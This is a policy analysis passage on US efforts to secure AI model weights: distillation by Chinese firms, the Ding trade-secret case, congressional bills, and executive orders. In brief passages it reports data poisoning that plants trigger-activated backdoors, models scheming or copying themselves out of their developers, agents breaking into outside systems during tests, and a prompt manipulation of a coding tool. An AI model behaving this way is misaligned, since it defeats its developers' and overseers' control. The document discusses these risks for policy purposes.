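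The evidence on security spending is less clear. A Financial Times report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. That could be because companies spend too little or because the work is very hard, and Anthropic did doubt in May that it could isolate its networks within two years. Probably both are true. The cause matters for policy because a legal duty can motivate companies but cannot by itself create the technology or train the engineers they need.

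The incentive argument, if it is right, also supports a security mandate or a subsidy, which are stronger measures than most of its supporters have sponsored. The bill that Kelly, Young and the select committee's leaders backed would have the National Security Agency write advice. Good advice makes defenses cheaper to design, but the company still pays for them and most of the benefit still goes to others.

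### What only the government can do

A private company cannot provide some defenses itself, no matter how much it spends. The NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers and may learn of an operation before the target does. Government investigators can check a person's foreign contacts against classified records when deciding on a security clearance, while a company's hiring staff must rely on references and public databases. The FBI can get warrants and arrest people.

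These powers matter because a foreign state can acquire technology in many ways. Lohn (2026), a specialist in AI and cybersecurity, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Beijing seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. China also buys data from commercial vendors, intercepts it in transit and gathers it through products such as drones and self-driving cars. A security team that watches only its own company's network would miss most of this activity.

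The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI shows the value of a view wider than any one company's. It describes distillation campaigns by Chinese firms against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which belong to four different companies. The firms spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would notice the pattern. The agencies advised American companies to compare records and, when they suspect distillation, to subtly alter their models' answers so that the copied data is less useful.

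Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, makes a similar case in a paper prompted partly by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The group argues that no company can defend against these threats alone and that the government should designate AI as critical infrastructure, like power grids and water systems. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, puts more trust in the industry, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government as a partner.

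Government involvement does not guarantee security, however. Lohn's testimony mentions the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which ran background checks for much of the federal government. The hackers took files from those checks, which would help a foreign service recruit an insider. An agency that vetted AI researchers would hold similar files and need to protect them better.

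The current measures also give developers little of the help this argument calls for. Section 6601 does not offer clearances to researchers or assign counterintelligence officers to the labs.

### The route through Congress

Presenting weight security as a defense problem also affects which committees handle a bill. Kelly and Young both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In the House, Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood lead the intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA. Their participation mattered because the Select Committee on China can investigate and recommend but cannot send a bill to the floor.

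The intelligence committees write a yearly bill, which Congress often folds into the defense act. The House sponsors introduced their proposal for an NSA "playbook" on June 12, 2025, and the defense act that became law on December 18, about six months later, gave the agency a similar task. By comparison, H.R. 8283, the House bill on model extraction, still had no recorded floor vote more than seven months after its unanimous committee vote.

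This is only one pair of bills, and the NSA proposal was cheaper and less contentious than sanctions on Chinese companies. Still, the comparison shows why anyone who cares about weight security, for whatever reason, would want the defense committees to take it up. A broader AI safety bill would probably go to the commerce committees, where it would compete with disputes over copyright, children's safety and state laws.

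Lobbyists for AI safety have used this route deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it directly advocated for Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which covers security requirements for Pentagon AI contractors. It says it also helped a section on assessing the department's AI models survive the final House-Senate negotiations, and helped shape both chambers' versions of a section on preparing for artificial general intelligence. The group describes these provisions as buried in thousands of pages, so few members of Congress would have had reason to study them.

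### What safety groups hope will follow

Americans for Responsible Innovation shares the concern about China but sees these measures as the start of a larger effort. When it endorsed the NSA playbook bill, its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "the first step toward hardening lab security". In the group's announcement, *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*, MacKenzie adds that independent experts think the country is years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced state attackers, which would mean that a playbook is not enough.

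The group expects Section 1513 to give companies that want Pentagon contracts a reason to build security into their products from the beginning. It expects the requirements to become a minimum standard for protection against model theft and tampering, and hopes that mandatory assessments of the Defense Department's AI models will set precedents.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has a different next step in mind. It is mainly worried about misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the link between spies and misalignment runs as follows:

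1. A hostile insider or outside hacker tampers with a model's training data.
2. The altered data makes the model behave in ways its users did not intend, perhaps only when a particular trigger appears.
3. The military relies on the model in a high-stakes setting, and commanders lose control of it.

Section 1513 covers the tampering. Apollo would also like the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to test the models they buy for scheming, or hiding their real aims, and to reject those that fail too often. It welcomed another section of the act that requires a Pentagon committee to consider how humans can override advanced AI systems. Apollo tests models for scheming, so it would probably benefit if the government required more of this testing.

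*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a more direct connection between spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of a company. Such a model would in effect be an insider threat, so some of the controls that stop a spy would also stop the model. This overlap is the best reason for a safety group to support security rules written with China in mind, because the rules could do some good even if Congress goes no further.

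It is too early to say whether the strategy is working. Section 1513 still sets no deadline for contractors. The main bills since then aim to punish Chinese companies, which does little to prepare for misaligned AI.

### The Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for a Chinese venture was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then began setting up his own AI company in China. He told investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less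 than two weeks later.

The documents in the Ding case described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a network card used in its supercomputers. This information would help a company build the machines used to train AI models. As far as the charges show, Ding took no model weights.

On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would. An FBI official said Ding had acted on behalf of China's government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the think tank associated with FDD Action, repeated that description in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

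On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

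The judge did uphold Ding's trade secret convictions, each of which carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one year minus a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

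In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that funds startups and runs programs for their founders. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that a law signed in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law also covers theft for private profit, so the sanctions do not contradict the judge's ruling.

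The Ding case is strong evidence that an insider can take valuable AI secrets from one of the world's best-resourced technology companies, but much weaker evidence of state espionage. Supporters of the national security framing can fairly point out that Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. A state that rewards people for bringing technology home may not need to recruit them as spies. But this connection to the state is looser than the one prosecutors alleged, and tighter control of the servers that hold model weights would not have stopped him.

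### Distillation is well documented, weight theft is not

There is far more public evidence of distillation. Another article in Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft*, OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts, and Anthropic warned that copied capabilities could come without the safeguards that prevent people from using AI for bioweapons or cyberattacks.

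The September advisory strengthened the charge because three government agencies signed it. They concluded that distillation was the core of the six Chinese companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data. In one case, MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

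Some of the dates are inconsistent, though. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. They list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September, but R1 came out that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or mixed up their dates. The error does not undermine the general finding, which several developers had reached separately, but it is a reason not to accept every claim in the document. The document's allegation of awareness is also weaker than an allegation of direction would be.

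Distillation is a different problem from weight theft because distillers never access the stored weights, but some lawmakers cite it as a reason for a weight security bill. The Gottheimer press release, for example, cites DeepSeek's distillation in support of the NSA playbook. Still, distillation does show that Chinese companies badly want the capabilities of American models and are willing to break rules to get them.

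No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Such thefts may have been kept secret, but estimates of the risk still have to rely on expert judgment and China's record in other industries, and nobody outside government can check them against actual cases.

### Who gains from the alarm

Many of the people who warn about Chinese theft have something to gain from being believed. AI developers would like help against competition from cheap Chinese models. Intelligence agencies gain work and influence, security firms gain customers, and politicians gain an issue on which few voters will oppose them. In the Ding case, officials and commentators described a theft for the Chinese government, but seven months later a judge found that the evidence did not support that claim. Even the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, concedes in *The AI Security Landscape*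 that cyber risks are easy to sensationalize and overstate.

But the same document says that the threat is real and that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents to break into systems and steal data. Some warnings also go against the speaker's interests. Anthropic gained little commercially by admitting in August that its safeguards did not cover state attackers with novel techniques. A contributor to War on the Rocks (2025) who has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy still argued that transparency was not enough, because China could gain a lasting military advantage by stealing or sabotaging American AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, found severe weaknesses in the labs' security. Its sources included lab researchers, who had little to gain by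 embarrassing their employers, but also intelligence professionals and data center executives, who might benefit from a large government program.

The objection gives good reason to doubt claims that Beijing directed a particular theft, unless the evidence is public. It does less to weaken the case for stronger defenses, which depends on what a capable state could do and how bad the result would be. Since a stolen model cannot be recalled, a fairly small chance of theft could justify a large expense.

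The government could settle part of this dispute by publishing an account of attempts to steal weights, with the sensitive details removed. Congress could ask for one before it votes on a mandate. The government did something similar in September, when it named six companies and listed the models they had copied, which let outsiders check the claims and notice mistakes.

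## Why lawmakers who oppose other AI rules support this one

If AI companies spend too little on security because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft, the obvious remedy is a law that makes them spend more. Most sponsors of bills on AI theft have not proposed one. A common explanation is that they are accelerationists, who dislike rules for AI developers but make an exception for theft by China. This describes a few prominent politicians well, above all President Trump. For most of the sponsors in Congress, there is too little public evidence to tell whether it is true.

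### The records of seven Republicans

The table covers seven Republicans who have sponsored bills on AI theft or played a large part in the wider debate over AI rules.

| Member | Theft of AI models | Testing, licensing and state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz, Texas | Has led no theft bill | Favors waivers from federal rules; led the 2025 push in the Senate to stop states from enforcing AI laws |
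| Senator Bill Hagerty, Tennessee | Led the BLADE Act | Has led no major bill |
| Senator Tim Scott, South Carolina | Original sponsor of the BLADE Act | Has led no major bill |
| Senator Todd Young, Indiana | Led the Senate's NSA playbook bill with Mark Kelly | Backed a 2024 bill on voluntary standards and testing |
| Representative Bill Huizenga, Michigan | Led H.R. 8283 | Has led no major bill |
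| Representative Darin LaHood, Illinois | Led the House's NSA playbook bill | Has led no major bill |
| Representative Jay Obernolte, California | Has led no separate theft bill | Co-led two bills with binding duties for developers; wants federal law to override some state laws |

Votes on state AI laws provide only limited evidence of lawmakers' views on AI regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Huizenga, LaHood and Obernolte voted for the bill, but the ban was only one part of an enormous package. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after a compromise between Cruz and another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, had collapsed. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

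Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, comes closest to fitting the accelerationist label. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes a "light-touch" strategy that starts with his SANDBOX Act. Under the bill, a company could ask the government to change or waive a federal rule that hinders its AI work. The White House science office would pass the request to the responsible agencies, and Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers.

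However, Cruz is a poor example of a lawmaker who opposes other AI rules but supports this one. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists him as a sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law that makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. He has also not led a bill on AI theft.

Hagerty, Scott, Young, Huizenga and LaHood have sponsored bills against AI theft, but none of them is among the named backers of the main general bills on frontier AI. They may oppose such general bills, or they may work on other committees, so the evidence doesn't show that they are accelerationists.

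Obernolte doesn't oppose other AI rules either, since he has spent much of 2026 trying to pass binding ones. Other Republicans are pursuing binding rules too. Josh Hawley of Missouri has a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a certain computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is working with Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a similar bill in the Senate.

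Trump fits the usual explanation much better. In a September post quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Yet in one section of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House both rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and promised to protect American ingenuity from theft by adversaries.

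### The case for protecting models and regulating little else

Lawmakers who prioritize fast AI development can have good reasons to worry about theft. In their view, the United States leads in AI because its companies move fast and the government mostly leaves them alone. A thief who copies a frontier model gets the benefit without paying to develop it. Cruz also warned that if China wins the race, the values built into AI will come from governments that use it to control people.

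Protecting property is also an ordinary job of government, and people who dislike regulation usually accept it. Police, for example, investigate burglaries without licensing homeowners. In Senator Bill Hagerty's announcement, he and Scott both describe distillation as stealing, and Scott extends the point to startups in his state. Trump's order likewise directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

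From this point of view, binding safety rules differ because Congress can impose them on American companies but not on Chinese ones. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump claimed in his post that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. If so, every month an American developer waits for approval shortens the American lead. But China already requires many public chatbots to be registered with the government before release.

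The argument counts both for and against a security mandate, a binding rule that would slow American developers' research but also protect their lead. Suppose the lead is nine months and a theft would erase it. If a mandate lowered the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it would save 1.8 months of lead on average (0.2 × 9). Someone who cared only about staying ahead should support the mandate if it delayed American developers by less than that. There are no good public estimates of the lead saved or the delay.

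One reply is that fast progress makes a stolen model obsolete sooner, so the better protection is to keep developing new models quickly. This argument works for a model that only answers customers' questions, but it is less convincing for one that can help design its successors, because a thief could use the copy to speed up their own research.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for the support for anti-theft bills. They overlap, and all of them predict votes for punishing Chinese distillers, so the 43–0 committee vote on H.R. 8283 does not help distinguish them. Their predictions differ more when an American developer has to pay.

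- **Rivalry with China.** Lawmakers support whatever keeps the United States ahead. They would accept costs for American companies if a measure denied China something valuable, and would care less about a rule with no connection to China.
- **Protection of industry.** Lawmakers support what American technology companies want. They would back a mandate only if the companies asked for it.
- **Low cost at home.** Lawmakers like measures whose costs fall on foreigners or federal agencies. They would avoid a mandate even if it did more to stop Chinese theft.
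- **Government capacity.** Lawmakers agree that the government can do things companies cannot, such as collecting intelligence on foreign hackers. They would support help from the NSA, and perhaps testing by it, but would see less reason to order companies to buy better security themselves.

The best explanation for the sponsors' records is that these bills impose little burden at home. The bills from Hagerty, Scott, Young, Huizenga and LaHood all give work to agencies or penalize foreigners. But this alone cannot explain how Congress has treated Nvidia, the American company that makes most advanced AI chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in the first week of December at which members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had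 been unaware of this. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "very willful blindness".

Rivalry with China explains the hearings better, and it also explains why both parties have backed tracking requirements for chips. But lawmakers suspected Nvidia of profiting from sales that ended up helping China, whereas an AI developer whose weights are stolen is a victim. A security mandate would require the victim to spend more on security, which may be harder for a politician to demand of a popular American company.

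Some evidence suggests that these lawmakers want to protect industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council endorsed Cruz's SANDBOX Act, and Senator Banks's antitrust bill gives developers a legal protection they want. But in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down. Trump responded by asking who had ever seen industry leaders call for regulation that would bankrupt them, so he was not taking instructions from the leading AI labs. The explanation could still be right if "industry" means the wider technology sector, including chip makers, cloud companies and startups.

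The government capacity explanation works well for Young and LaHood, whose bills gave the job to the NSA. According to Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*, the agency's advice would cover physical security, threat detection and contingency plans. The explanation fits the sanctions bills less well because they do little to strengthen anyone's defenses.

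### Bills that would bind American developers

The general bills on frontier AI are a better test, because each would impose duties or costs on American developers.

| Bill | Named backers | Weight security | Other main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Subramanyam, Peters (D) | Large developers must publish and follow a security plan; developers must report weight theft within 15 days | Outside audits; federal law replaces some state laws |
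| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The same six | Weight theft is a critical incident; company plans must cover weight security | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for plans |
| American AI Security Act (September 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Mandatory requirements; details unclear |
| MONITOR Act (by December 2026) | Schiff (D) | Unclear | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Beyer, Jacobs (D); Maloy (R) | Unclear | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability |
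| Revised FRONTIER Act (by December 2026) | Trahan (D) | Unclear | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The draft Great American AI Act contains the clearest duty to protect weights. The draft applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Section 111 of the text published by Representative Trahan's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would give these large developers a year to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to explain how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer.

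A company would write its own plan, as under California's SB 53, but licensed outside auditors would judge whether the plan was adequate, meaning roughly that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The company could leave details out of the published version to protect its trade secrets or security. Any frontier developer that discovered unauthorized access to its weights would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 15 days. Each violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation.

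These duties apply regardless of the thief's nationality. The draft treats weight security as part of preventing catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. The provision that mentions weights in the draft's cybersecurity title requires only a report. So the draft, a general safety proposal led by a Republican and a Democrat, would impose stricter weight security requirements on large developers than any of the distillation bills.

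DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the 269-page draft within hours. Obernolte, a Republican willing to regulate frontier AI, had already tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Democrats' reluctance to give up state laws probably explains part of his difficulty.

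In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier AI provisions into a separate bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, names the same four supporters and describes duties that increase with a developer's size. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes an important change, a new Commerce Department official who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Depending on what that official wrote, the bill could have produced something close to a federal weight security standard. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text.

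Senators were discussing their own version by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. This looks like a trade in which companies accept federal duties in return for relief from state laws. A bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would instead create a risk board and allow testing before release (Senator Warner's office, 2026). It defines a frontier model by the threat the model could pose to national or economic security or public health, without a computing threshold.

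Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, contains mandatory requirements. The bill appears to have attracted little attention, and it is unclear who sponsors it, exactly what it would require, or whether it covers model weight security.

By December, the trade over state laws had been dropped. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest, since it would place government evaluators inside companies and let a federal center limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

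It is also the only one of the three bills with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act, but he has not formally backed it. That may be partly because the revised bill no longer overrides state laws.

Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, also sponsored the antitrust bill with Republican Jim Banks that would help developers defend themselves against espionage. Banks is not among the MONITOR Act's named backers. This fits the explanation that cost at home matters, because the antitrust bill is the cheaper of the two. But the MONITOR Act has had only a few weeks to gather sponsors. A Republican might also reject it because it requires approval for every advanced model, and still accept a narrower duty to protect weights.

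All of these bills combine weight security with audits, testing, liability or licensing, so a lawmaker who opposes one of them does not necessarily oppose the duty to secure weights. The lack of floor votes is not very informative either, because *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### From Executive Order 14409 to the September accord

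The administration changed its position on frontier models during 2026, though not as far as these bills would go. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that less than three months before the Great American AI Act draft, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. On May 21, Trump rejected an order on frontier AI hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's note *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

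On June 2 he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409. It sets up a voluntary process:

1. Agencies design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
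4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

A further clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

The order lists theft as a concern but assigns no agency to protect developers' weights. Its only safeguards for models, which include rules on cybersecurity and insider risk, apply while the government has access to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, but nearly all of the order's specific instructions concern attacks.

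Pressure for binding rules grew in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about self-improving AI and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Trump dismissed the warnings and promised in a September 19 post that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill, arguing in a letter that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the elections.

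*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking a bill normally requires unanimous consent, so one senator's objection is enough to stop it. The blocks are therefore firm evidence about the senators who objected but weak evidence about other Republicans.

According to Lau and colleagues, Trump signed an accord on frontier model safety on September 29 with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. Good internal controls might include protecting model weights, but it is unclear whether the accord requires this.

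The accord asks companies for several things that the general bills would require by law, such as outside audits, which suggests that the administration doesn't oppose all safety measures. Trump seems to object mainly to rules that Congress or a regulator could enforce, at least when the companies say they'll act voluntarily.

### Whether the voluntary system is really licensing

Critics argue that the distinction between voluntary and mandatory rules is already unclear. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up classified NSA benchmarks and a review period before release. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency must publish its proposals and can be sued over the result.

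In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished the report, adds that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals for companies' releases.

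The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that large companies had seen it while the administration largely left out open-source developers.

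By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) had called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues later wrote that Schiff's MONITOR Act effectively formalizes what the administration already does.

The White House has the better legal argument, because the order expressly disclaims any power to require approval and a developer that skipped the review would not violate it. But a company would take a considerable risk by refusing. The government is a large customer and controls exports, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to require licenses for two of Anthropic's models. In December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, which is unusual under a purely voluntary agreement.

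Although the administration is hostile to regulation, it has accepted a large government role in releasing American models. Developers face delays and lose some control over their customers, so a low burden at home cannot fully explain support for weight security rules. The administration seems most comfortable with a government role when the rationale is security, the NSA does the technical work and the president keeps the discretion. This gives some support to the government capacity explanation, but it also suggests a fifth explanation, that some politicians who oppose AI regulation mainly oppose limits on what their own side can decide.

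### What a floor vote would reveal

Congress could learn more from a recorded vote on a narrow bill than from sponsorships. The bill would require every frontier developer to reach a stated security level, such as SL4, by a fixed date, with inspections and penalties. It would leave out licensing, liability and state laws, and it would have to stand alone instead of being attached to the defense bill.

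If rivalry with China drives support, most Republicans who have sponsored sanctions should vote for such a bill, since it would protect the American lead in AI more directly than a list of distillers. If protecting industry matters most, Republicans should vote as AI companies want, but the companies disagree. OpenAI has asked for security requirements, while smaller developers might see them as rules that only the richest companies can afford to meet. If low domestic cost explains the support, Republican votes should drop sharply once the bill specifies a cost.

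Lawmakers' positions on amendments would help to separate these explanations further. Those who believe in government capacity should prefer a version in which the NSA provides intelligence, staff clearances and part of the money. An amendment to make the standard voluntary would appeal to those who care mainly about cost. Another could limit the bill to theft by foreign states, so that it would not require defenses against ordinary criminals or a model copying itself. Lawmakers worried mainly about China could support that limit, while those concerned about safety would probably oppose it.

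The result would still be hard to interpret. Trump's position would influence Republican votes whatever members thought of the bill, and senators could avoid a vote on the bill itself by blocking debate. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a vote on frontier AI more likely but gives Republicans a partisan reason to vote no. Some Democrats might also reject a bill that protected the companies' property and did nothing else about safety.

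The most informative individual votes might be those of Scott and Young, whose terms run until January 2029. Both have sponsored measures against AI theft, but neither has yet had to vote on a separate bill that would make American developers pay for such measures.

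## The case against the national security framing

Some critics of the national security framing would object to it even if it won bipartisan support for a strict security mandate. Few of them want model weights to be easier to steal, but they expect the framing to do harm elsewhere in AI policy. Their objections rest on different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

### How a problem becomes a security threat

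Much of the criticism draws on securitization theory. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that danger alone does not make something a security issue. Somebody has to persuade others to treat it as one, a process they called securitization. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorism does. Governments accept the accidents as a fact of life but have fought terrorism with mass surveillance and war.

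Securitization happens in three steps:

1. Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that a thing worth protecting faces a threat to its survival. That thing is usually the state, but it can be an industry or a way of life.
2. An audience, such as legislators or the public, accepts the claim. Until then there is only an attempt at securitization.
3. The government uses measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as special powers, and the issue leaves ordinary debate.

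Securitization theory's founders generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where opponents can contest the response. Some scholars of climate change disagree, because treating a real emergency as an emergency could bring the money and effort it needs. Supporters of weight security could make the same argument.

Statements of the kind described in the first step are easy to find in the debate over AI theft, such as FDD Action's talk of an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. Exceptional measures are harder to find. H.R. 8283 went through committee in the ordinary way and would have officials publish a list, and Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write advice. The theory fits the executive branch better, since the administration kept its framework for testing AI models secret and asked OpenAI to restrict access to a new model. But those steps responded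 mainly to the fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks, not to theft.

Audience acceptance is also difficult to measure. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, calls the original test for it rather vague. The review cites research on Britain's 2003 invasion of Iraq, for which Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement without winning over the public. The 43–0 committee vote on H.R. 8283 is similarly ambiguous, since members may have accepted that China threatens the country's survival or supported the bill merely because it was cheap.

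As Balzacq and colleagues explain, some scholars have dropped the division between normal and exceptional politics and study how officials turn threats into routine practice. Weight security clearly counts as securitization on this looser definition, but so do many other laws against a danger, so the label is little help in judging whether a law is bad.

### The race as a reason to reject regulation

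In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes a pattern he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. He argues that when politicians and companies present AI as a race the country must win, any rule that might slow developers seems to help the rival, so governments postpone safety rules until they have won. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up less safe.

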